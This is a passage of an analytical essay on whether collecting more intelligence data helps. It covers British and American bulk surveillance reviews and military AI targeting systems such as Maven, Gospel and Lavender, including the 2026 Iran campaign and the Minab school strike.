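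These admissions could make the agency look incompetent, but officials who brief the Treasury usually want money, and a backlog is a good argument for more staff. The March paper, which appears in The Intercept's *Digint Imbalance* (2016), also makes the situation look less reckless. According to the paper, outside the highest-priority investigations, investigators often did not assess all the raw internet data they received, partly because other sources, such as a written summary of a phone call, were likely to give them more for less effort. An investigator who reads ten summaries instead of one day of somebody's raw internet traffic may be using the time well.

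MI5 still wanted to collect more. In the March paper, it sought both to assess everything it already collected to an acceptable minimum standard and to monitor the internet use of many more targets. It would have needed enough new staff for the existing backlog and the additional material.

The best-known figure on unread intelligence concerns PRESTON, a British programme that intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people and organisations named in warrants. A 2009 study found that PRESTON had collected more than 5 million items in six months, and that 97 percent were "not viewed". Staff had therefore opened about 150,000, or roughly 830 a day. The study raised concerns about this because a minister had approved every warrant. Somebody had made a case for monitoring each target, so PRESTON's items were more likely to matter than items picked at random from bulk collection of the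 public's internet traffic.

Even so, an unopened item is a missed clue only if it contains something relevant that the agency did not learn in another way, and if a person who opened it would have recognised its importance in time to act. Most of what a suspect sends or receives in a day is presumably irrelevant, since terrorists also order food and message their families about everyday matters. The figure also depends on what counts as an item, because one hour of web browsing could produce a single item or hundreds.

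Suppose that 50 of the 5 million items mattered. If staff had picked 150,000 items at random, they would have found one or two of the 50. If they had started with the right targets and contacts, they might have found 45. In both cases 97 percent of the items would have stayed unopened, so that percentage alone is not enough to tell whether staff missed nearly everything that mattered or found most of it.

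GCHQ's *Preston Study*, the set of slides behind the figure, also reports that most of the useful material on the April 2009 G20 summit in London came from traditional sources, mainly PRESTON. This shows that a programme can leave almost all of its material unread and still be the best source available, although staff may have missed important material in PRESTON.

### Why the agencies wanted the haystack

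Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA from 2005 to 2014, defended bulk collection at a conference in 2013 by saying "You need the haystack to find the needle". His argument is the same as the one for keeping an archive of bank reports, that old records become valuable once investigators have a suspect. Call records can show whom the suspect spoke to before anyone was watching. On this view, nobody needs to read the rest, so a larger archive takes more storage and computing power but hardly any more attention.

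The British government used a similar argument in 2016, when it asked Parliament to renew the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. The opposition wanted an independent check, and David Anderson, a barrister and then the official reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, carried it out. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) gives both sides of the dispute about overload, as former insiders had presented them to Parliament.

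William Binney, a technical director at the NSA until he retired in 2001, told Parliament that bulk collection buries analysts in data and makes them lose focus, and that this had cost lives. He wanted agencies to select what was meaningful at the point of collection or soon afterwards, and discard the rest. David Wells, an intelligence officer at GCHQ from 2005 to 2013, compared an agency's archive to Google, whose users are not overwhelmed by the billions of pages it covers and usually find an answer on the first page of results. David Pepper, a former director of GCHQ, said Binney's method would prevent analysts from working backwards from a new suspect to the rest of a network.

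Anderson sided mostly with Wells and Pepper, after GCHQ had shown his team the filters that discard data at several stages. But he called the risk of drowning in data undeniable, and he thought Binney was plainly right that agencies should cut the volume for analysis as fast as possible. Both sides want people to read very little of the data, but they disagree about how much of it to keep.

The comparison with Google works best when the analyst has something to search for, such as a phone number. When agencies have no suspect yet, they search for patterns of behaviour instead, which brings back the problem of false alarms about rare cases.

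### What Anderson's team checked

Anderson's review is the most thorough public attempt to find out whether bulk collection worked. His team of four included a former technical director of GCHQ, a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, and a barrister who had spent years challenging secret evidence on behalf of terrorism suspects. They questioned about 85 officials and studied about 60 cases. In many of these cases, they compared what staff told them with intelligence reports written at the time. For each power, they asked whether it had contributed significantly to a result and whether a less intrusive method could have achieved it.

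Several cases fit Alexander's argument well:

- In 2015 GCHQ searched its records for new phones used by people it knew to be plotting attacks in Britain. It found one, traced its contacts and uncovered a group whose attack was hours away. The police stopped it. No single phone would necessarily have looked suspicious without the others.
- After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ sorted through about 1,600 phone numbers, email addresses and other leads within days. It estimated that asking foreign companies about each one could have taken many months.
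- In Afghanistan, GCHQ used bulk data to locate a group of hostages within 72 hours of their capture. The content of the kidnappers' communications then showed that the hostages were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them.

The system in the French case also meets Simon's test for usefulness, because it took in a vast archive and produced a short list, leaving people with less to read.

Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved their operational case for three of the four powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of communications from phone and internet companies, and keeping large sets of personal data. The fourth, hacking devices in bulk, had never been used, and he called the case for it distinct but not yet proven.

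Anderson acknowledges most of his method's limits. The agencies picked the cases, so the review can show that bulk collection sometimes worked but not how often. Anderson says that he saw a small sample, and that a few success stories cannot establish the value of a power without examining failures too. He did not compare costs with benefits, or ask whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on analysts. He also did not test whether half as much data would have produced the same results, which is the comparison needed to show that collecting more data produced better intelligence.

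The agencies' own statistics are weaker evidence than the cases. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception, but a count of reports does not measure what anyone learned. GCHQ also stated that 95 percent of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were discovered only through bulk data. That figure excludes attacks that nobody detected, so it cannot show what share of all attacks the data revealed.

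### Two programmes with measured results

The clearest evidence against collecting more comes from the NSA's domestic call-records programme. From 2006, under a court order, the agency collected call records from certain American phone companies and kept them for five years. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Analysts could look up a number they had reason to link to terrorism, then the numbers in contact with it, and then the contacts of those numbers.

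The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American government body, examined the programme in 2014 with access to classified files. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack. The records sometimes gave investigators additional leads or showed that a foreign plot had no American link, but they mostly duplicated what the FBI was already finding itself.

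Overload doesn't explain this failure well, because the NSA looked up only about 300 numbers in 2012 and analysts were not overwhelmed with results. Another possible explanation is that the programme collected too few records. *NSA dissenters warned of possible privacy backlash in 2009* (Dilanian, 2014) cites former officials who said that the programme missed most mobile calls, and that some NSA staff already doubted its value in 2009 partly for that reason. Other officials said it captured under 30 percent of American call records. More complete records might have produced more leads, but the board mainly found that the programme duplicated the FBI's work, and a larger archive might only have duplicated more of it.

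Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a number that a court had approved. The FBI's director expected this to work at least as well as the old system. According to official transparency reports, the NSA still received 534 million records in 2017, from orders covering 40 targets, and 434 million in 2018, from orders covering 11. These counts include duplicates.

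In a report published in February 2020, the oversight board set the new programme's cost against its results:

| Call-records programme, 2015–2019 | |
|---|---|
| Cost | about $100 million |
| Intelligence reports | 15 |
| Reports that gave the FBI information it did not already have | 2 |
| Investigations opened as a result | 1 |

The other new lead concerned a person whom the FBI looked into and then dropped. The programme cost roughly $6.7 million per report and $50 million per new lead. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down in early 2019.

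Few other published figures link an intelligence programme's cost to the number of things it revealed that nobody else knew. This count gives no credit to reports that confirm what the FBI already suspects, even though they can save time. One investigation could also be worth $100 million if it stopped an attack, and the public does not know how it ended. But the NSA itself decided that the programme was not worth its cost and difficulties, which is hard to explain if it had large benefits that the count left out.

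These results don't apply to all bulk collection. Anderson pointed out that the British power covers more types of communication and allows more types of search, and that MI5 made 20,042 applications to use its records in 2015. The board was much more positive about another American programme, which collects the communications of chosen foreigners abroad. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it, and it had revealed previously unknown plots. This didn't surprise the board, because analysts had a reason to pick each target. In these two American cases, monitoring chosen targets was far more productive than keeping records of everyone.

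### Two attacks and three explanations

After an attack, an agency usually turns out to have held some information about the attackers. Snowden cited attacks in France, Canada and Australia to argue that the authorities had watched so many people that they failed to understand the information they had. But an agency that watches thousands of suspects will probably have some future attackers among them, even if it reads every file carefully. To blame overload, an investigator needs to show that somebody would have acted differently with more time. The investigator also needs to rule out that the information never reached the person who needed it, or that the person had it but did not believe it.

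In May 2013 Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale murdered the soldier Lee Rigby on a London street. MI5 already knew of both men. The Intercept suggests that the agency's trouble handling large volumes of data may have contributed. It lists two warning signs that MI5 missed: records of phone calls to an extremist in Yemen and an online message about murdering a soldier.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee gave a different account of the message in its November 2014 report. Adebowale had sent it to an extremist abroad in December 2012 through an American internet company's service, and the British agencies did not have it until after the murder. The company's software had closed some of his other accounts over suspected links to terrorism, but nobody had told the authorities. The committee considered the message the one piece of evidence that might have been decisive, since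 MI5 would have made Adebowale a top priority if it had known. The case therefore suggests that the problem was a failure to share information. It also supports collecting more, although a report from the company would have been enough.

Limited attention did matter in another way. The committee criticised delays in MI5's handling of both men, including a slow application for more intrusive monitoring of Adebowale, which was not in place when the attack happened, but it did not think the delays had been decisive. MI5 receives hundreds of new leads a week and had to decide which suspects to spend time on. Software that searches documents faster does little to relieve this type of overload, because the excess is in people to investigate rather than documents to read.

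Fixed beliefs may explain why Israel failed to anticipate Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. In *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023), Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages that described the assault in detail. Many of the officers who read it considered it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals-intelligence unit warned that Hamas had rehearsed an attack much like the one in the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

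The Israeli army's own investigation, published in February 2025, reached a similar conclusion. Senior officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that the army would have warning if this changed. On the night before the attack they noticed unusual signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and found harmless explanations for them. More time to read would not obviously have helped, because the people in charge had discussed the most important evidence and misjudged it, which is the kind of failure Betts described.

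The two explanations overlap, however, because beliefs also determine what goes unread. Israeli officials told the *New York Times* that the signals-intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack because it thought this was a waste of effort. Any agency with more material than listeners has to choose what to ignore, and it chooses according to what it already believes about the enemy. Extra staff would have helped only if somebody had assigned them to the radios. Having too few listeners also gives an agency less chance to discover that its beliefs are wrong.

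Neither case shows that unread material caused the failure. Two attacks are too few to establish how often unread material causes such failures, and both became famous partly because investigators found a dramatic warning in the files. A backlog may contain equally important warnings about attacks that never drew an inquiry, or it may contain no warnings.

### What a proper measurement would need

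To find out whether collecting more improves intelligence, an agency would have to compare results at different volumes of collection. It could withhold one source from randomly chosen investigations and count what the other investigations learned from that source. Few directors would risk this where lives are at stake. It would be easier to close an investigation without the source and then check whether the source would have changed the outcome.

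A test of whether collecting more helped would have to measure results that are more common than attacks. MI5 told Anderson that bulk data had played a significant part in each of the seven British plots disrupted between November 2014 and mid-2016. With about four plots a year, no statistical method could detect whether a 20 percent rise in volume had prevented one more. The oversight board's count of new leads is a better measure because leads are more frequent and the count excludes what investigators would have learned anyway. The test would also have to count the hours people spent on leads that came to nothing, which an agency's collection budget does not include.

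The agency would also need to know what it had missed, so staff would have to open some of the items that nobody chose to open. This takes a lot of reading when important items are very rare. If 50 of PRESTON's 4.85 million unopened items were important, staff would have to read about 280,000 random items to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, nearly twice as many as they opened in the six months. Sampling only the most suspicious targets would require reading fewer items, but could not show what was in the rest.

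Without such measurements, outsiders have to rely on records that somebody selected. Snowden chose which documents to copy and journalists chose which to publish, and complaints about overload make better stories than memos about a database that works. The newest of the documents on overload is from around 2012, so they cannot show how agencies cope with today's volumes or tools. Anderson's cases have the opposite bias, since the agencies chose them in order to keep their powers.

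The two sets of records are reliable evidence that MI5 collected more than it could assess in 2010 and that GCHQ used bulk data to uncover a plot in 2015. They don't show how often such things happened, and secrecy is only part of the reason. Anderson, who had access to the agencies' internal papers, asked how they judged the success of bulk interception. The agencies had made little attempt to measure it, and he had the impression that they thought its value too obvious to need checking.

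## What happened when military systems produced more than staff could vet?

Military staff have to finish their checks before an air strike because it cannot be reversed, whereas an intelligence agency can still read a neglected message a week later. American doctrine divides the work that leads from sensor data to a strike into steps, which this table simplifies.

| Step | What happens | What a person has to check |
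|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones, satellites and listening equipment record a place or person | Usually nothing |
| Identification | An analyst or a program picks out a vehicle, building or person | Whether it is what it appears to be |
| Target development | Analysts write a file on the target's location, use and importance | Whether the sources are current and agree |
| Vetting | Other intelligence staff review the file | Whether the intelligence behind it is accurate |
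| Validation | Planners and lawyers review the proposed attack | Whether it serves the commander's aims and is lawful |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Specialists model the weapon's effects | Who lives or works nearby, and whether the site is on a no-strike list |
| Approval and attack | A commander decides and a crew fires | Whether anything has changed since analysts wrote the file |
| Assessment | Analysts examine the site afterwards | What the weapon hit |

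Staff can spend weeks on these steps for a fixed target such as a bunker, but they may have only minutes for a moving vehicle. In that case, a few people do most of the steps at once.

Software speeds up the early steps most. In the later steps, people still have to compare each file with its sources (vetting) and judge the purpose of the attack (validation), so extra files give them more to review.

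### Drone video and the Uruzgan strike

Military systems were collecting more than analysts could review well before software proposed any targets. In 2009, Air Force drones recorded about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan, nearly three times as much as in 2007, according to Christopher Drew's *Military Is Awash in Data From Drones* (2010) in the *New York Times*. Watching all of it once, about 210,000 hours, would have taken 160 analysts a year, with each watching six hours a day for 220 days.

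The Air Force needed many analysts for each drone, because several specialists have to follow a live video feed, compare it with other sources and record it. General James Cartwright, then the second most senior American officer, said in 2010 that it took 19 analysts to handle the video from one Predator drone. He expected that a drone with a planned sensor that could film a whole town at once would need 2,000.

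Before dawn one day in February 2010, three vehicles were driving through Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, where a team of American special forces was operating. A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed their observations to the crew, who described the convoy to the commander on the ground. Helicopters then attacked it. The people in the vehicles were civilians, and the attack killed as many as 23 of them.

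Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's inquiry, found that the ground commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were going. McHale blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" by the Predator crew, who had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. The crew had disputed the analysts' reports of children. The vehicles had also turned away from the American team and were several miles from it when the helicopters fired.

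Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel reported a different explanation in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (2011). Military officials told them that the crew had been watching the video while keeping up with dozens of instant messages and radio exchanges, and had not given the reports of children enough attention.

In the cockpit transcript, the crew read the message and argued with it. Overload can explain why a crew misses a message, but it does not explain this response well. The crew expected an attack on the soldiers they were protecting and doubted the evidence against it more than the evidence for it. Israeli officers did much the same with the Hamas plan. Still, a busy crew has less time to reconsider, and almost everything the commander knew about the vehicles had come through this crew.

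### Why Project Maven began

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to turn the Pentagon's huge volume of data into usable intelligence faster. Its first task was to build software to detect and label objects in drone video, so that analysts could spend less time watching it. Google supplied technology until 2018, when it withdrew after staff protests, and the software company Palantir took a leading role.

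According to the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, the Pentagon first presented Maven as help for analysts with too much footage, but its role later grew. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, describes its two main parts as a set of programs that recognise objects in images and video, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text on one screen and helps staff choose targets.

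The early version passes Simon's test, since a program that scans ten hours of video and marks two minutes worth seeing saves an analyst nearly ten hours. But when a program marks possible targets, each mark starts a file that somebody has to vet, so saving work for the people who watch video can create more work for the people who check files.

American officials first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, notes local reports of up to three civilian deaths in the Iraqi strikes. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. This evidence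 doesn't establish whether the software contributed to his death, since people and other sources also shaped the choice of targets.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has publicly described one of its targeting systems, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that Israel had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year. He said that during the fighting of May 2021, the new system produced 100 in a day, and the army attacked half of them.

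The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it had struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or a little over 100 a day. The totals cover every target struck, including those people found without the Gospel.

The best-known claim about rushed approvals concerns Lavender, a system said to mark individuals as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham reported it in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and contributed nothing beyond approving it.

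At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours, compared with 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Abraham's sources said the army had accepted such short checks after staff reviewed a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a person's sex can remove women from the list, but it cannot identify men the system has wrongly marked as militants.

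The army denied this account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the army's rules and international law.

No outsider has inspected the software or timed the approvals. The officers described their own work in detail, but they were anonymous and a journalist chose them. The army did not say how long analysts spend on each name, and a rule that they must examine each target independently does not show that they had time to do so. The two accounts also overlap, because a database that combines several sources into a score works much like a system that identifies suspects if busy staff treat a high score as an identification.

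The civilian death toll is weaker evidence about the software than it may appear. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data from May 2025 that imply 83 percent of the Palestinians killed in Gaza were civilians. The calculation assumes that anyone the army had not listed by name as a fighter was a civilian, so the true share may be lower. The article also blames Israel's approach to intelligence and its choice of targets.

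In 2023, Israeli officials argued that AI reduced targeting errors and improved estimates of collateral damage, Just Security reported. A very high death toll does not directly refute that claim, because an army can correctly identify a militant, correctly estimate that attacking his home will kill 15 of his neighbours, and attack anyway.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, which cites CENTCOM for the larger figure. That averages about 340 targets a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also gives a total of more than 13,000, but for the first month.

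The campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, was far slower. In January 2015 the Pentagon counted 3,222 targets damaged or destroyed in the first five months, about 21 a day. The Iran campaign was about 16 times as fast, although its count covers targets "struck", a looser category than "damaged or destroyed".

The contrast makes software look more important than it probably was, because the enemies were so different. Islamic State's fighters moved among civilians in pick-up trucks, whereas Iran had air bases, missile sites and naval yards that American analysts had studied for decades.

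The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a closer match. Coalition aircraft attacked 19,898 aim points in about a month, according to the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers* (2003). An air force could therefore attack on this scale before any of the current software existed, but the 2003 campaign was not necessarily faster, because one target can have several aim points.

These figures count the targets American forces struck, and there is no public figure for how many targets software proposed. A missile base that analysts listed in 2005 and a truck that a program noticed on the morning of the strike each count as one target. Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer writing for the Washington Institute, says the Maven Smart System identified and prioritised targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning inside it. CENTCOM also hasn't published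 how many proposals its staff rejected, which would be some evidence of whether they were really checking them.

### Review minutes per target

The largest change since the 2003 invasion of Iraq may be in how many people targeting requires. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tested Maven in a series of exercises. About 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed roughly 2,000 during the invasion. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

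CENTCOM has not said how many people checked targets in Iran, so the table uses three assumed staff sizes, with each person checking for ten hours a day. The middle column is for staff who examine two proposals for each target struck, a ratio inferred from Kochavi's figures for 2021.

| Staff | 342 targets a day | 684 proposals a day | 1,000 targets in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 minutes | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
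| 100 | 2 hours 55 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes | 1 hour |
| 2,000 | 58 hours | 29 hours | 20 hours |

The figures are total staff time, which several people have to share. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm each need to look at a target, each has about six minutes per proposal with a staff of 20.

The last column understates the time available for each target on the real first day, since planners had chosen most of that day's targets before the war. If 100 people had spent 20 working days on the list, they would have had 20 hours for each of 1,000 targets. Staff have less time for targets they find after the fighting starts.

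Even 35 minutes is about a hundred times as long as the 20 seconds Abraham's source described. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 342 targets in less than two hours. Approvals get that short because an organisation assigns very few people to the check or expects very little from it, not simply because the campaign is fast.

Software also speeds up approval. An officer told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The software may have saved him the time he used to spend searching for documents, or he may have spent less time checking the evidence. We can't tell which from his hourly total, but automation bias makes the second more likely.

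### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said in March that at least 168 people had been killed (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Later reports put the number at about 156, including at least 120 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall separating the two was added between 2013 and 2016. The separation had therefore been visible in satellite images for about ten years.

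The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November 2026. The fullest official account so far is a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American intelligence maps still showed the school as part of the base, and it had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime".

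Leaks from the investigation suggest that AI played a larger part. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the school strike, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, but others said it had been nearly complete for months.

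Staffing may also have mattered. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan American newsletter, cites a Bloomberg report of cuts to the office that works to prevent civilian deaths. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian account of the same report, adds that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody on it examined the Minab site before the attack. Both outlets are hostile to the Pentagon's leaders, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the staffing figures.

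If the number is right, the team could not have properly reviewed the whole opening list. If the staff had 20 ten-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent two hours on each target, but one person would have had 12 minutes. Twelve minutes might be enough to compare a recent satellite image with the file, if the reviewer thought to ask for one.

It is unclear whether a program picked the school as a target. Software may have recommended it from fresh data, or only passed on an entry that people had made years earlier. It is also unclear what "over-reliance" refers to. Staff may have trusted a recommendation without opening the file, or opened it and found the same outdated description that the software had used. In the second case, reading the file for longer would not have helped, because only a check against an independent source could have exposed the mistake.

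An American force without AI could have made this error too. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA put the building on the target list, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have caught the mistake listed the embassy at its old address. It was the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign. A system that produces recommendations much faster from old database entries gives staff more such errors to find, unless someone updates the data first.

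### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi and Airwars attempted the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. They compared Airwars's records of alleged American strikes from the two years before American forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia with those from the two years after. Shabibi dates the introduction to December 2017, citing Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the results.

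| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

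The rise in harm per strike could easily be due to chance. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that wide would appear roughly a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but it may have had a cause other than Maven.

The rules for strikes also changed in 2017. That March, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon moved approvals away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise attacks. Looser rules would probably have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per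 strike, even without new software. Airwars's "before" period includes about eight months under these rules.

Shabibi claimed only that he found no evidence that AI reduced harm, and he acknowledged that other changes contributed to the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. AI may still have prevented some deaths through better software, while looser rules caused more.

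A stronger study would use as its baseline the months between March and December 2017, when the new rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived. It would compare Somalia with a country where the rules changed in the same way but commanders had no such software. Because there were so few strikes, even this study could probably detect only a very large effect.

The military's count of civilian casualties is far lower than anyone else's, so official figures would not settle the question. By February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties, a woman and a child, from its entire air campaign in Somalia. But The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019 alone.

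### The case for faster systems

Supporters argue that software can prevent the mistakes tired people make. Its performance doesn't decline in the fourth hour of a video, and it can compare every proposed target with every no-strike list in seconds. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns for fewer civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm. A program that flagged every target file with imagery more than a year old might have caught the error at Minab.

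The best example from the Iran war involves warning aircraft crews rather than choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat warnings to crews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to the Washington Institute. Such a warning is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because a pilot loses little by turning away, whereas misidentifying a target can kill a family.

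Published figures for how accurately Maven recognises objects are old and low. Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Her book describes first-generation models that scored below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10. Current models are probably much better, but the Pentagon has not published a comparable score for the version it used in Iran.

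Better recognition of vehicles also leaves open the hardest question, which is who is inside them. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi reports that a survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were farm workers driving home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

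The second argument is that automation frees people for such judgements. If software does the searching, 100 analysts could spend their whole day checking who is in the vehicle and whether the file is out of date. This works if commanders keep the analysts and limit the number of targets. But the 18th Airborne Corps used the software to do the same work with a hundredth of the people, and CENTCOM may have cut the team whose job was to ask the harder questions. Both were management decisions, and a different commander with the same software could decide the opposite.

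### Did more strikes bring better information or better results?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said American forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces and that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, was effectively blockaded.

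In July Cooper told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios reporting cited by O'Connor. A faster system runs through such a list sooner. Planners normally attack the most important targets first, so the 13,000th is likely to matter much less than the 100th, but each adds one to the total. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

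Nobody can know how a slower campaign would have gone. Iran might have done more damage if American forces had needed six months to hit the same sites. A government can also survive heavy bombing for political reasons that no targeting system affects. The 13,000 strikes did not produce the outcome Washington wanted, but that does not show they achieved nothing.

Somalia has a similar record over a longer period. American forces carried out 48 strikes there under President Biden and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Over the same year and a half, al-Shabaab, the jihadist group that controls much of the south, retook most of the territory it had lost in 2022 and 2023. But at least 77 of the 132 strikes in 2025 hit the local branch of Islamic State, supporting a regional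 offensive that pushed that group back. The Somali government's political crisis also contributed a lot to al-Shabaab's gains. Strikes seem to have helped where soldiers were advancing on the ground, but the number of strikes is a poor guide to who held territory.

To show that faster targeting brought better information, the Pentagon would have to examine a random sample of struck sites and publish how many matched their target files. It would need separate figures for targets that software proposed and targets that analysts found, covering the same type of target in the same month. If software had improved the information, a larger share of its targets would be genuine, and investigators would find fewer civilian deaths per target.

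To measure strategic results, commanders would have to state before a campaign what the strikes should change, such as how many missiles Iran fires or how many tankers pass through Hormuz each week. Analysts could then check whether those numbers changed more in weeks with more strikes. The comparison could still mislead, because commanders strike more when the enemy is more active.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. Africa Command no longer publishes casualty assessments after its strikes in Somalia, and sometimes does not say where they took place.

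## Who answers for a decision that nobody had time to check?

When an air strike, a patent or a refused insurance claim turns out to be a mistake, the file usually contains the name of a person who approved it. Other people can ask that person why, but whether they get a useful answer depends on what the person did before signing.

"Responsibility" can mean causing an outcome, being answerable for it or being legally liable for it. A person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without their action. They are answerable if they owe other people an explanation. They are liable if a court can punish them or make them pay.

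Suppose a doctor employed by an insurer reads a patient's file and refuses to pay for a scan. Her decision leaves the patient with the bill, she can explain it, and a court can make the insurer pay if the refusal broke the contract. Now suppose she signs 3,000 refusals a day that a program has prepared. The insurer is still liable and her name is still on every letter, but the program's rules decided the result. Neither she nor the people who wrote those rules looked at the patient's file, so a patient who asks why his claim failed will not find anyone who considered it.

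### How Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 claims

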